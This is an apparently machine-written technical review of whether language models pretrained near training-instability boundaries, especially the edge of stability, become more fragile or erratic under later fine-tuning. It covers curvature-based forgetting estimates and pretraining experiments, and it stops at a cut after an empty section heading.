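# Are models trained near instability boundaries less predictable under later fine-tuning?

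## What the question means and the concepts it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a much longer first round of training. It usually involves little data and small changes to the weights, the numbers that make up the network. Developers use it to adapt general language models to particular jobs, and they want to predict how it will affect everything else the model has learned. One hypothesis is that this effect depends on how the first training went. Small changes in training settings can move a run from one regime to another, such as from steady progress to instability, and a model trained close to such a boundary might react more strongly or more erratically to later fine-tuning.

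### Pretraining, safety training and later fine-tuning

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that for OLMo-2, an openly documented model, this stage covered 4 trillion tokens of web text and took more than 90% of the computation. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

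Next, in safety training, developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or pairs of better and worse answers (as in direct preference optimisation, DPO) until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. Safety is often measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a safety-trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) starts with a rate near zero by design.

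A customer with a few thousand support conversations, or the developer adding a skill, may later fine-tune the model. This can weaken refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics alone caused a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) remarks that most well-meaning developers probably do not know they are deploying a less safe model. The practical reason for wanting behaviour to survive small updates is that the original developer tested the model before them. If brief fine-tuning on arithmetic can undo a refusal, those test results no longer describe the model in use.

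### Loss, learning rate and sharpness

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training means lowering it. We can picture a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, computes the slope at the current location and takes a step downhill. The learning rate, η, sets the step size.

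How large a step is safe depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For a single weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. For a network with billions of weights, it is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue, λ, is the sharpness. A sharp point is like the bottom of a narrow ravine, where a small sideways step raises the loss much more than it would at a flat point.

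A one-dimensional example shows how learning rate and sharpness interact. Let the loss be ½λ(x − x*)², where x is the single weight and x* its best value. The slope at x is λ(x − x*). A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so the error after the step is

(x − x*) − ηλ(x − x*) = (1 − ηλ)(x − x*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. If ηλ is below 1, x approaches x* from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so x overshoots x* but lands closer to it than before. If ηλ is above 2, each overshoot lands farther away than the last and the error grows exponentially. Training is therefore stable only while the sharpness, λ, is below 2/η.

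With many weights and a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately in this way, so the steepest direction determines whether gradient descent is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, and twenty steps shrink it to about 1% of its starting size. Raising η to 0.11 changes the factor to −1.2, and twenty steps enlarge the error about 38 times. In the shallow direction, both runs converge at nearly the same pace.

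### The edge of stability

This calculation is the basis for the textbook advice to measure the sharpness and keep η safely under 2/λ. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when neural networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, sharpness keeps rising for as long as training is stable. An η that starts safely under 2/λ may therefore not stay there. They named this rise progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, trained with extremely small steps, sharpness climbed from about 6 to over 2,200. Training that network with a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken more than 16,000 steps, whereas training at η = 0.16 took 329.

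More surprisingly, training did not diverge when the rising sharpness reached the threshold. In a small network trained at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200, the weights began to swing along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as in the quadratic example, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The loss then kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks.

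Later theory supplied a mechanism, which Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis summarise in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026). As the oscillations grow, terms of the loss beyond the quadratic ones start to matter, and these push the weights towards flatter regions. The oscillations then shrink, sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derived equations for the averaged path of the oscillating weights, and these accurately predicted long stretches of training in small networks.

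In an experiment that bears directly on fine-tuning, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to the edge of stability at η = 2/200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. The learning rate limits sharpness, so lowering the rate allows sharpness to rise further.

These results held exactly only for full-batch training, which almost nobody uses in practice. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, and sharpness then settles below 2/η. The smaller the batch, the lower it settles. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) showed that a different quantity, batch sharpness, does settle at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Liao and colleagues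 traced the gap between ordinary sharpness and 2/η to gradient noise, which enlarges the oscillations and so strengthens the push towards flatter regions of the loss.

In practice, optimisers often use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that momentum raises the threshold at large batch sizes and lowers it at small ones. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales the step for each weight, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled landscape.

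| Training method | What settles | Level | Level at β = 0.9 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | Sharpness | 2/η | – | Cohen and colleagues |
| Full batch with momentum | Sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η | Cohen and colleagues |
| Mini-batch | Batch sharpness | 2/η | – | Andreyev and Beneventano |
| Mini-batch with momentum, large batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η | Andreyev and colleagues |
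| Mini-batch with momentum, small batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 0.2/η | Andreyev and colleagues |
| Adam, without weight decay | Sharpness of the rescaled loss | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η | Kalra and colleagues |

Researchers could only recently test whether language model pretraining also runs at the edge of stability, because probing the Hessian of a large model takes so much compute. Kalra and colleagues used a substitute that takes less compute, based on the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation,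 simulated training on it at a range of learning rates, and recorded the rate at which the simulation diverged. In many cases that rate was very close to the one actually in use. Training no longer ran at the edge once the learning rate had decayed far enough, or when the batch was small.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, dispute the finding about small batches. They varied learning rate and batch size together in a 150-million-parameter model and found that most of training stayed within a factor of two of the edge at every batch size they tried, down to a single sequence. At small batch sizes, noise caused the instability, so shrinking the batch could trigger it. They object that the simulations of Cai and colleagues lasted at most 50 steps, which at a small batch size is too little data for some instabilities to appear. The objection seems fair,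 although the two groups also approximated curvature differently and Meterez and colleagues tested only one model size. Both groups agree that runs leave the edge when the learning rate decays. In the cosine-decay runs of Meterez and colleagues, curvature then began to grow again.

Most models spend much of their pretraining at the edge of stability. They differ in the ceiling on sharpness, which halves when the learning rate η doubles, and in whether the learning rate fell far enough before the end of training for sharpness to rise again. A high learning rate can therefore keep a run at the edge and still produce a comparatively flat model.

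### Three kinds of boundary

The edge of stability is a relation between a model's weights and the learning rate, so whether a model is at the edge depends on the optimiser in use. With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate raises the curvature threshold for instability tenfold, so a model that was at the old threshold is now far below the new one. The weights do carry their curvature into fine-tuning, and any influence of the edge on later fine-tuning would have to come largely through that curvature.

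A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which may or may not come back down. LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* documents two major spikes in the training of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. The first lasted about 34 checkpoints, until the team restarted from the checkpoint before it. The second came after the restart and lasted about 8. Developers disagree about how much spikes matter if the loss recovers. When Marin, another open training project, published the loss curve of its 32-billion-parameter model, some observers declared the run doomed, while others told the team privately that things were probably fine. Spikes have several causes, and crossing a stability threshold is one candidate.

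A critical data fraction is a property of the training data. It is the share of the training mix at which a model's learning from one kind of text jumps instead of rising gradually. Some kinds of text make up a tiny share of pretraining mixes. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) notes that less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's mix come from Wikipedia. The paper reports a jump in models trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. Its 410-million-parameter models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix, and about 80% of the facts at 40%.

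These boundaries differ in kind, so we can infer little about the others from evidence about one. A model is near the edge of stability when it has a certain curvature for a given learning rate. A checkpoint can be near a spike only in the sense that it was saved shortly before or after it. Near a critical data fraction, the optimiser may be stable throughout, but it is uncertain whether the model will acquire a body of knowledge or a behaviour at all.

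### Shift and spread

"Less predictable" could also refer to two different things, the average change in a model's score after fine-tuning (the shift) or how much that change varies between runs (the spread). Suppose two models both score 80 on a safety test. A developer fine-tunes each of them many times on the same data and changes only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Model A drops to 70 every time. Model B stays at 80 with half of the seeds and drops to 60 with the other half. Both models have the same shift, an average loss of 10 points, but the spread is zero for model A and large for model B. One trial is therefore enough to show the developer what fine-tuning does to model A, while one trial of model B will lead the developer to believe either that fine-tuning is harmless or that it is twice as damaging as it is on average.

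Both shift and spread occur in real models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, which is shift. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, which is spread. Some apparent spread can come from the measurement, however. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues repeated the same test on a single fine-tuned model, with some randomness in how it generated its answers. Spread also occurs outside safety tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found marked differences in accuracy between five seeds on several standard language-understanding tasks.

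Two pretraining runs that differ only in their seeds may also produce models that respond differently to the same update. An experiment that repeats only the fine-tuning would not detect this difference.

Most studies measure shift rather than spread, largely because measuring spread requires repeating every run many times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives this as the reason comparisons across several seeds are rare, and Fraser and colleagues also note that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings. The studies closest to the present question, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), also measure shift. Both examine how much a model forgets after fine-tuning and connect the amount to the learning rate in pretraining. A model that reliably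 forgets more is worse to fine-tune, but a developer who knows this can plan for it. If the outcome varies from seed to seed, the developer has to test every fine-tuned copy.

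## What theory predicts about curvature and later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights a short way from where pretraining left them. If the move is short enough, calculus gives an estimate of how much the model forgets. This estimate depends on the curvature of the loss, which the learning rate controlled during pretraining. That is the main theoretical reason to expect pretraining settings to matter later. It predicts a shift in the average outcome, but there is much less theory about the spread of outcomes.

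### Distance and curvature

Let θ be the pretrained weights, Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on pretraining data. Forgetting is then the rise in L between θ and θ + Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the loss near θ by a second-order Taylor expansion:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient at θ and H the Hessian. They argue that long pretraining makes g small, so the middle term drops out and

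forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved, and κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. Dropping the gradient term is less safe for a checkpoint saved at a high learning rate, because its weights are still oscillating along the directions of highest curvature, where the gradient may not be small.

How much a move raises the loss depends on its direction. In the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a move of 0.1 along the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, while the same move along the shallow direction raises it by 0.005. κ can equal the sharpness λ but never exceed it, so λ gives the worst case. For an average case, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to every weight raises a quadratic loss on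 average by ½γ² times the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues. The worst case and the average can differ greatly in a language model, since Meterez and colleagues measured eigenvalues spanning six orders of magnitude in theirs. Real fine-tuning follows neither the steepest direction nor a random one, so κ has to be measured.

The distance depends mostly on how the fine-tuning is done. In models with 30 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found it roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and independent of pretraining length. Doubling the fine-tuning rate should therefore roughly quadruple the estimated forgetting if κ stays the same. If two base models are fine-tuned with the same settings, their estimated forgetting should differ mainly because of κ.

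### How a high learning rate can protect a model

Long and Bartlett (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, show that if the gradient points along the steepest direction of a quadratic loss, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by

−η(1 − ηλ/2)‖g‖².

A gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss only while the curvature λ is below 2/η, so training at a high learning rate stays out of very sharp regions. Substituting λ = 2/η into the forgetting estimate, ½λ‖Δ‖², gives an upper limit. By this estimate, fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance ‖Δ‖ raises the pretraining loss by at most ‖Δ‖²/η. Cutting the pretraining learning rate tenfold raises this limit tenfold.

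Suppose a developer pretrains with plain gradient descent at η = 0.001 and saves a checkpoint. The developer then lowers the learning rate to 0.0001, trains until sharpness has risen to the new cap, and saves another. The table compares the two checkpoints during fine-tuning.

| | Saved at η = 0.001 | Saved after decay to η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness λ, at the cap 2/η | 2,000 | 20,000 |
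| ηλ when saved | 2 | 2 |
| Loss added by a move of 0.01 along the sharpest direction | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| ηλ when fine-tuned at 0.0002 | 0.4 (stable) | 4 (unstable) |
| ηλ when fine-tuned at 0.00005 | 0.1 (stable) | 1 (stable) |

Both checkpoints were exactly at the edge of stability when the developer saved them, but the same weight change along the sharpest direction raises the loss ten times as much in the decayed checkpoint, which is the sharper of the two. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0002 multiplies the error along that direction by 0.6 at each step in the flatter model and by −3 in the sharper one. After five steps, an initial error of 0.0001 in the sharper model has grown to about 0.024 in size, and its contribution to the loss has risen from 0.0001 to almost 6. A real network would probably settle in a flatter region instead of diverging, but its weights could end up far from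 where they started. At a fine-tuning rate of 0.00005, neither model is unstable.

The fine-tuning settings thus determine how close each model is to instability. Andreyev and colleagues showed that small changes can be enough to cross the boundary. They restarted image classifiers from checkpoints at the boundary with a slightly higher learning rate, a smaller batch or, when batches were already small, more momentum. The loss spiked, and curvature then settled near the level that matched the new settings. Changes that made training more stable caused no spike. Fine-tuning usually changes several of these settings at once.

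Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) separates closeness to the edge from sharpness even more clearly. SAM computes each gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current weights, and Long and Bartlett derived its edge:

(‖g‖/2ρ)(√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1).

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.02, the SAM edge is about 1.9, whereas the edge for gradient descent is 20. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, sharpness under SAM closely followed the SAM edge and was about a tenth of its value under gradient descent, at a similar training loss. The networks trained with SAM were at the edge throughout training and ended up unusually flat.

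### What the example assumes

The example assumes that sharpness reaches the cap. Long and Bartlett trained an image classifier by gradient descent at four learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.01, for 12 hours each, and it reached the edge only at the larger ones. A model trained at a rate too low to reach the edge may have sharpness well below 2/η. A short learning-rate decay may also end before sharpness has risen to the new cap.

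One direct test in a language model did not show the expected rise in sharpness when the learning rate decayed. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion trained two copies of a late checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 more steps. One copy kept a constant learning rate of 0.0002, and the other's rate decayed linearly to zero over the second half. They expected sharpness, which they estimated by adding small noise to the weights, to rise only in the copy with decay. It followed a similar course in both and even fell slightly. They suspect this was because the training data changed or the run was too short. Released checkpoints do support their account that decay raises sharpness, but this experiment was their attempt to isolate the effect by intervention, and they acknowledge that the rest of their evidence is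 correlational.

The example also uses a single λ for two different losses. The stability of fine-tuning depends on the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, while forgetting depends on the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The two Hessians are probably similar when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data. When the data is very different, a direction with high curvature for one loss might be nearly flat for the other. Kalra and colleagues proposed checking this with relative critical sharpness, which measures the curvature of one loss along the update direction of another. They used it to choose how much pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning.

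Finally, the example moves the weights along the sharpest direction, but fine-tuning may move them in other directions. A high learning rate could therefore cap the sharpness without changing the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues raised this possibility and measured that curvature, κ, in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. In these models at least, κ fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate rose, and it was also lower in models trained with SAM. The researchers attribute SAM's benefit to this lower curvature rather than to smaller weight changes during fine-tuning.

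### Step size, sharpness and lost features

The estimate takes the move Δ as given. Rofin and colleagues studied why some moves erase more of the old model than others, using a diagonal linear network, a model small enough to inspect. The network predicts a number from 100 inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Each weight is a product u·v of two trained parameters. A small change in u changes the weight in proportion to v, so weights near zero grow slowly while large ones change quickly.

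The pretrained network uses inputs 23 to 66, and the fine-tuning task needs inputs 0 to 45. Inputs 46 to 66 matter only to the old task, so their weights show forgetting directly. Fine-tuning uses fewer examples than inputs, so many sets of weights fit the new data perfectly, including some that keep much of the old model.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned this network with small and large steps, both of which reached almost zero loss on the new data. Small steps left the network close to its pretrained weights, while large steps erased much of what only the old task needed. They then held the learning rate fixed and compared runs that started from points of different sharpness. Runs that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more of the old task. Their explanation draws on theory by Even and colleagues (2023): near the stability threshold, stochastic gradient descent behaves as if it had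 started from smaller weights, so it preserves less of the starting point.

Such a toy model can only show that the mechanism is possible. Rofin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the first 100 steps of fine-tuning OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model. They interpolated along each update and measured the fine-tuning loss and how far the model's internal representations drifted from those of the base model. Drift grew about linearly with step length, but the loss followed a convex curve, so each further stretch of the step reduced it less. A larger step therefore causes more drift per unit of loss removed.

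For gradient descent on a quadratic, Long and Bartlett's formula lets us write this down. A step along the steepest direction has length η‖g‖ and lowers the loss by η(1 − ηλ/2)‖g‖², so the distance travelled per unit of loss is

1 / (‖g‖(1 − ηλ/2)).

The distance travelled for a given improvement depends only on the gradient and the product ηλ. With the gradient fixed, raising ηλ from 0.4 to 1.6 quadruples that distance, whether the increase comes from a higher fine-tuning rate or a sharper model. Rofin and colleagues observed this equivalence in OLMo, where starting from later, sharper checkpoints at a fixed fine-tuning rate had the same effect as raising the rate.

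Springer and colleagues offer a competing theory that doesn't involve learning-rate decay. They analysed a two-layer linear network trained by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where there is no edge of stability. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the loss that later noise adds. If the network has width d and the noise in each weight has standard deviation γ, that increase is 2dγ²σ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of size 3 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of size 1 raises it by 1. A similar result holds for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task.

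On this account, long pretraining makes a model fragile because the model has learned more small features, and a constant learning rate would not prevent that. Both mechanisms could operate in one run, but the remedy depends on which is the main cause. If it is learning-rate decay, a developer can change the schedule, but if it is the learned features, the developer may have to choose between a better base model and a less fragile one.

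### Small batches and Adam

The example's direction also holds for small batches, though the numbers differ. With momentum, the small-batch level is 2(1 − β)/η, the same as for plain mini-batch training at a learning rate of η/(1 − β), which is ten times η when β = 0.9. Andreyev and colleagues confirmed that momentum at η = 0.001 and plain stochastic gradient descent at η = 0.01 settled at about the same sharpness, although the two runs followed different paths. Pretraining with small batches can therefore leave a model's sharpness far below 2/η.

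The stability threshold for fine-tuning also depends on batch size. At a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0002 with β = 0.9, the threshold is 19,000 with large batches and only 1,000 with small ones. The flatter model in the table, with a sharpness of 2,000, would be stable with large batches and probably unstable with small ones. This comparison is rough because the small-batch threshold refers to batch sharpness, and Andreyev and colleagues treat it as an empirical indicator for momentum methods, not a proven criterion. They also tested fairly simple image classifiers, not language models.

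Adam weakens the argument more seriously. Its threshold limits only the rescaled sharpness, and *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the ordinary sharpness can meanwhile go on rising. The forgetting estimate, however, uses the ordinary Hessian. If P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors, roughly the typical size of each weight's recent gradients, the cap of 38/η guarantees only that

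½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ (19/η)ΔᵀPΔ.

The ceiling now depends on which weights move as well as how far they move. If fine-tuning restarts Adam, it also builds a new P from the fine-tuning gradients, so the boundary can shift even at the same learning rate.

Mini-batch training with Adam seems to preserve the inverse relation between learning rate and curvature, though at a lower level. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that in ResNet-32, an image classifier, rescaled sharpness late in training was proportional to 1/η but reached only 16–27% of the full-batch threshold. These figures are medians over two seeds, and the experiments do not establish where the stability boundary for mini-batch Adam lies. For a developer choosing between two learning rates, the proportionality matters more than the level. Watts and colleagues also measured the fall in κ in models pretrained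 with a variant of Adam, so ordinary curvature did follow the learning rate there, although theory does not guarantee it.

### How well the estimate fits

Springer and colleagues compared the quadratic estimate with the real loss in three 30-million-parameter models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. They moved the weights in a straight line, either in a random direction or towards a version fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. In both cases, the estimate fitted well close to the base model, but the real loss was substantially higher than the estimate farther out. They concluded that rising sharpness is not enough to explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile.

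Watts and colleagues found the opposite error, with ½ΔᵀHΔ usually overstating the rise in pretraining loss. They computed it from the actual weight change Δ in each of many fine-tuning runs on code and compared it with the measured rise. The formula was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and overstated the rise by more as the rate increased.

| | Springer and colleagues | Watts and colleagues |
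|---|---|---|
| Model size | 30 million parameters | 60 million parameters |
| Pretraining | 32–128 billion tokens, Adam with weight decay | 12–192 billion tokens, the same optimiser or SAM |
| Peak pretraining rate | 0.0003 | Tuned for each budget, 0.0003–0.001; also varied separately |
| Fine-tuning data | News topics | Computer code |
| What they compared | Loss along a straight line from the base model | Loss at the end of each run, over many fine-tuning rates |
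| Error for large moves | Estimate too low | Estimate usually too high |

The two papers share several authors and use the same family of models, so different research traditions are unlikely to explain the conflict. Their longest runs also had similar ratios of tokens to parameters. The papers differed in their fine-tuning data and in how far fine-tuning moved the weights. Either difference could matter, because the formula uses only the curvature at the starting point. Its estimate is too low if the loss gets steeper along the way and too high if the loss levels off.

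An experiment by Meterez and colleagues suggests one reason for levelling off. They continued training from checkpoints of a 150-million-parameter model, using two simplified versions of the loss. One replaced the network with a linear approximation but kept the usual loss function for language models, cross-entropy. The other replaced the whole loss with a quadratic. From the checkpoint at 70% of training, the linear version predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 3.5–7.7% of the training budget, depending on batch size, but the quadratic did so for only 1.0–4.8%. Much of the quadratic's error therefore came from how it approximated cross-entropy. When predictions are already very wrong, cross-entropy grows about in proportion to the error in the network's outputs, not to its square, so a quadratic would overestimate the loss. Changes in the network itself could still push the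 real loss above the estimate, as in the models of Springer and colleagues.

The quadratic approximation was much more accurate late in training. From the checkpoint at 90%, it held for 8.4–10% of the budget, and 10% was the most that could be measured. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model and is usually brief. But Meterez and colleagues kept training on the same kind of data, and fine-tuning on different data may move the weights in directions where the approximation fails sooner.

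Watts and colleagues found that the formula fitted best for models pretrained at high peak rates or with SAM, and worse as the token budget grew, so it is least accurate for the sharp, long-trained models that raise the most concern. The evidence supports using the formula to rank similar models under small updates, but not treating the 1.0 in the worked example as a forecast. Given the results of Springer and colleagues, the estimate is not a safe upper bound either.

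### One function, many sharpnesses

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how a network is parameterised, that is, on how its weights encode the function it computes. Watts and colleagues acknowledge this. A single weight from the diagonal network shows the problem. Let the loss be ½(uv − 1)². Both u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give uv = 1, so they make identical predictions and have zero loss. The sharpness at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

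Because of this difference, gradient descent at η = 0.1 is stable at the first point and unstable at the second. Sharpness therefore helps predict what a given optimiser will do to given weights, but it is not a property of the function the network computes. If two models have different architectures or scale their weights differently, a developer cannot conclude from a larger λ that one is more fragile than the other.

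The full expression ½ΔᵀHΔ is less vulnerable to rescaling the weights, because H and Δ change together and the product stays the same for the same change in the function. Fine-tuning may still produce a different change in the function after the rescaling, since most optimisers are sensitive to scale. Watts and colleagues therefore note that κ describes a base model together with a fine-tuning run, not the base model alone. Their comparisons hold the architecture and the fine-tuning recipe fixed, which avoids most of the problem.

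### Chaotic training and spread

The forgetting estimate gives a single value for a given weight change, so it cannot explain why two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would end at different weights. Theories of chaotic training come closer to explaining this. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, consider two copies of a network whose weights differ very slightly. If the difference lies along the direction of highest curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies it by |1 − ηλ|. When this factor exceeds 1 on average over a run, the copies separate exponentially, even though both remain in a bounded region and their loss may keep falling. If ηλ stays at 2.1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps would enlarge the difference almost 14,000 times.

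Training can still succeed when it is chaotic in this way. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a range of learning rates in which nearby runs often diverged from each other, but networks still reached 90% validation accuracy about as fast as they did at any other learning rate.

Tuci and colleagues tried to explain how well chaotically trained networks generalise, not how they respond to fine-tuning. They proved a bound on the worst-case gap between training and test loss. The bound depends on all the eigenvalues of the Hessian through the "sharpness dimension", which is roughly the number of directions one can include before contraction outweighs expansion. When they trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with a variant of Adam, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Flatness may therefore help a model keep its abilities through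 fine-tuning without making it generalise better beforehand.

The same growth factor can be applied to fine-tuning. In the worked example at a rate of 0.0002, each step would shrink a small difference between two fine-tuning runs along the sharpest direction by 40% in the flatter model and triple it in the sharper one. Theory therefore predicts extra spread when the fine-tuning rate is too high for the base model's sharpness, not simply because pretraining ran at the edge. This prediction concerns weights, and two copies' weights can move far apart in directions that hardly affect their answers. Only repeated fine-tuning with different seeds can show whether their behaviour also diverges.

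## Pretraining experiments that vary learning rate, schedule and length

If the curvature argument is right, changing a pretraining setting should change how much a model later forgets. Several research groups have tested this by pretraining a series of models that differ in one setting, fine-tuning them on the same data and measuring the result. This design can show causation because the researchers control the only setting that differs. It also takes a lot of compute, so the largest series use models with fewer than 200 million parameters.

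### Longer pretraining

Springer and colleagues varied the length of pretraining by training models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, doubling the amount each time. Every run started from scratch and lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to zero on a cosine schedule. Saving checkpoints from one long run would have taken less computation, but each checkpoint would have had a different learning rate. In the longest run, the 30-million-parameter model saw over 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 usually recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

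Before any fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. Meanwhile, the base model kept improving, but more and more slowly. The noisy model's perplexity is the base model's perplexity plus the increase from the noise, so it follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the base model improves faster than that increase grows and rising afterwards. They named the upturn catastrophic overtraining.

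A larger perturbation makes the turning point come earlier because it multiplies the damage but leaves the base model's gains unchanged. Under the quadratic estimate, doubling the perturbation quadruples the damage. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

| Pretraining tokens (billions) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the base model | 40.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
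| Damage from a small perturbation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity after the small perturbation | 40.5 | 36.6 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 31.9 |
| Perplexity after one twice as large | 42.0 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 39.1 |

After the small perturbation, the model trained on 64 billion tokens performs best. After the larger perturbation, the model trained on 32 billion tokens performs best, and the model trained on 128 billion performs worse than the one trained on 8 billion.

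Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on ten datasets, including grade-school mathematics, code and several classification tasks, varying the fine-tuning learning rate instead of the noise level. At any fixed rate, longer pretraining again led to a larger rise in web-text perplexity, and at higher rates the upturn came after less pretraining. At high enough rates, the models with the longest pretraining sometimes did worse even on the fine-tuning task.

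In practice, developers tune the fine-tuning rate, and a model with longer pretraining may be able to learn a task at a lower rate, which could make up for its greater sensitivity. To test this, Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on each task and averaged three fine-tuning runs. In the 30-million-parameter models, web-text perplexity still turned upwards on four of six datasets as pretraining lengthened, and task performance eventually deteriorated on two. A rate below the best one could delay the upturn, but the model then learned less of the task.

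These runs show that longer pretraining under this schedule makes small models more sensitive. Stretching a cosine schedule also stretches the time a model spends at low learning rates, so the runs do not separate the effect of length from that of learning-rate decay. The last tenth of the longest run covered almost 13 billion tokens, over three times as many as the entire shortest run. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the theory that decay causes the sensitivity and the theory that the many small features a model learns in a long run cause it.

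### Forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss

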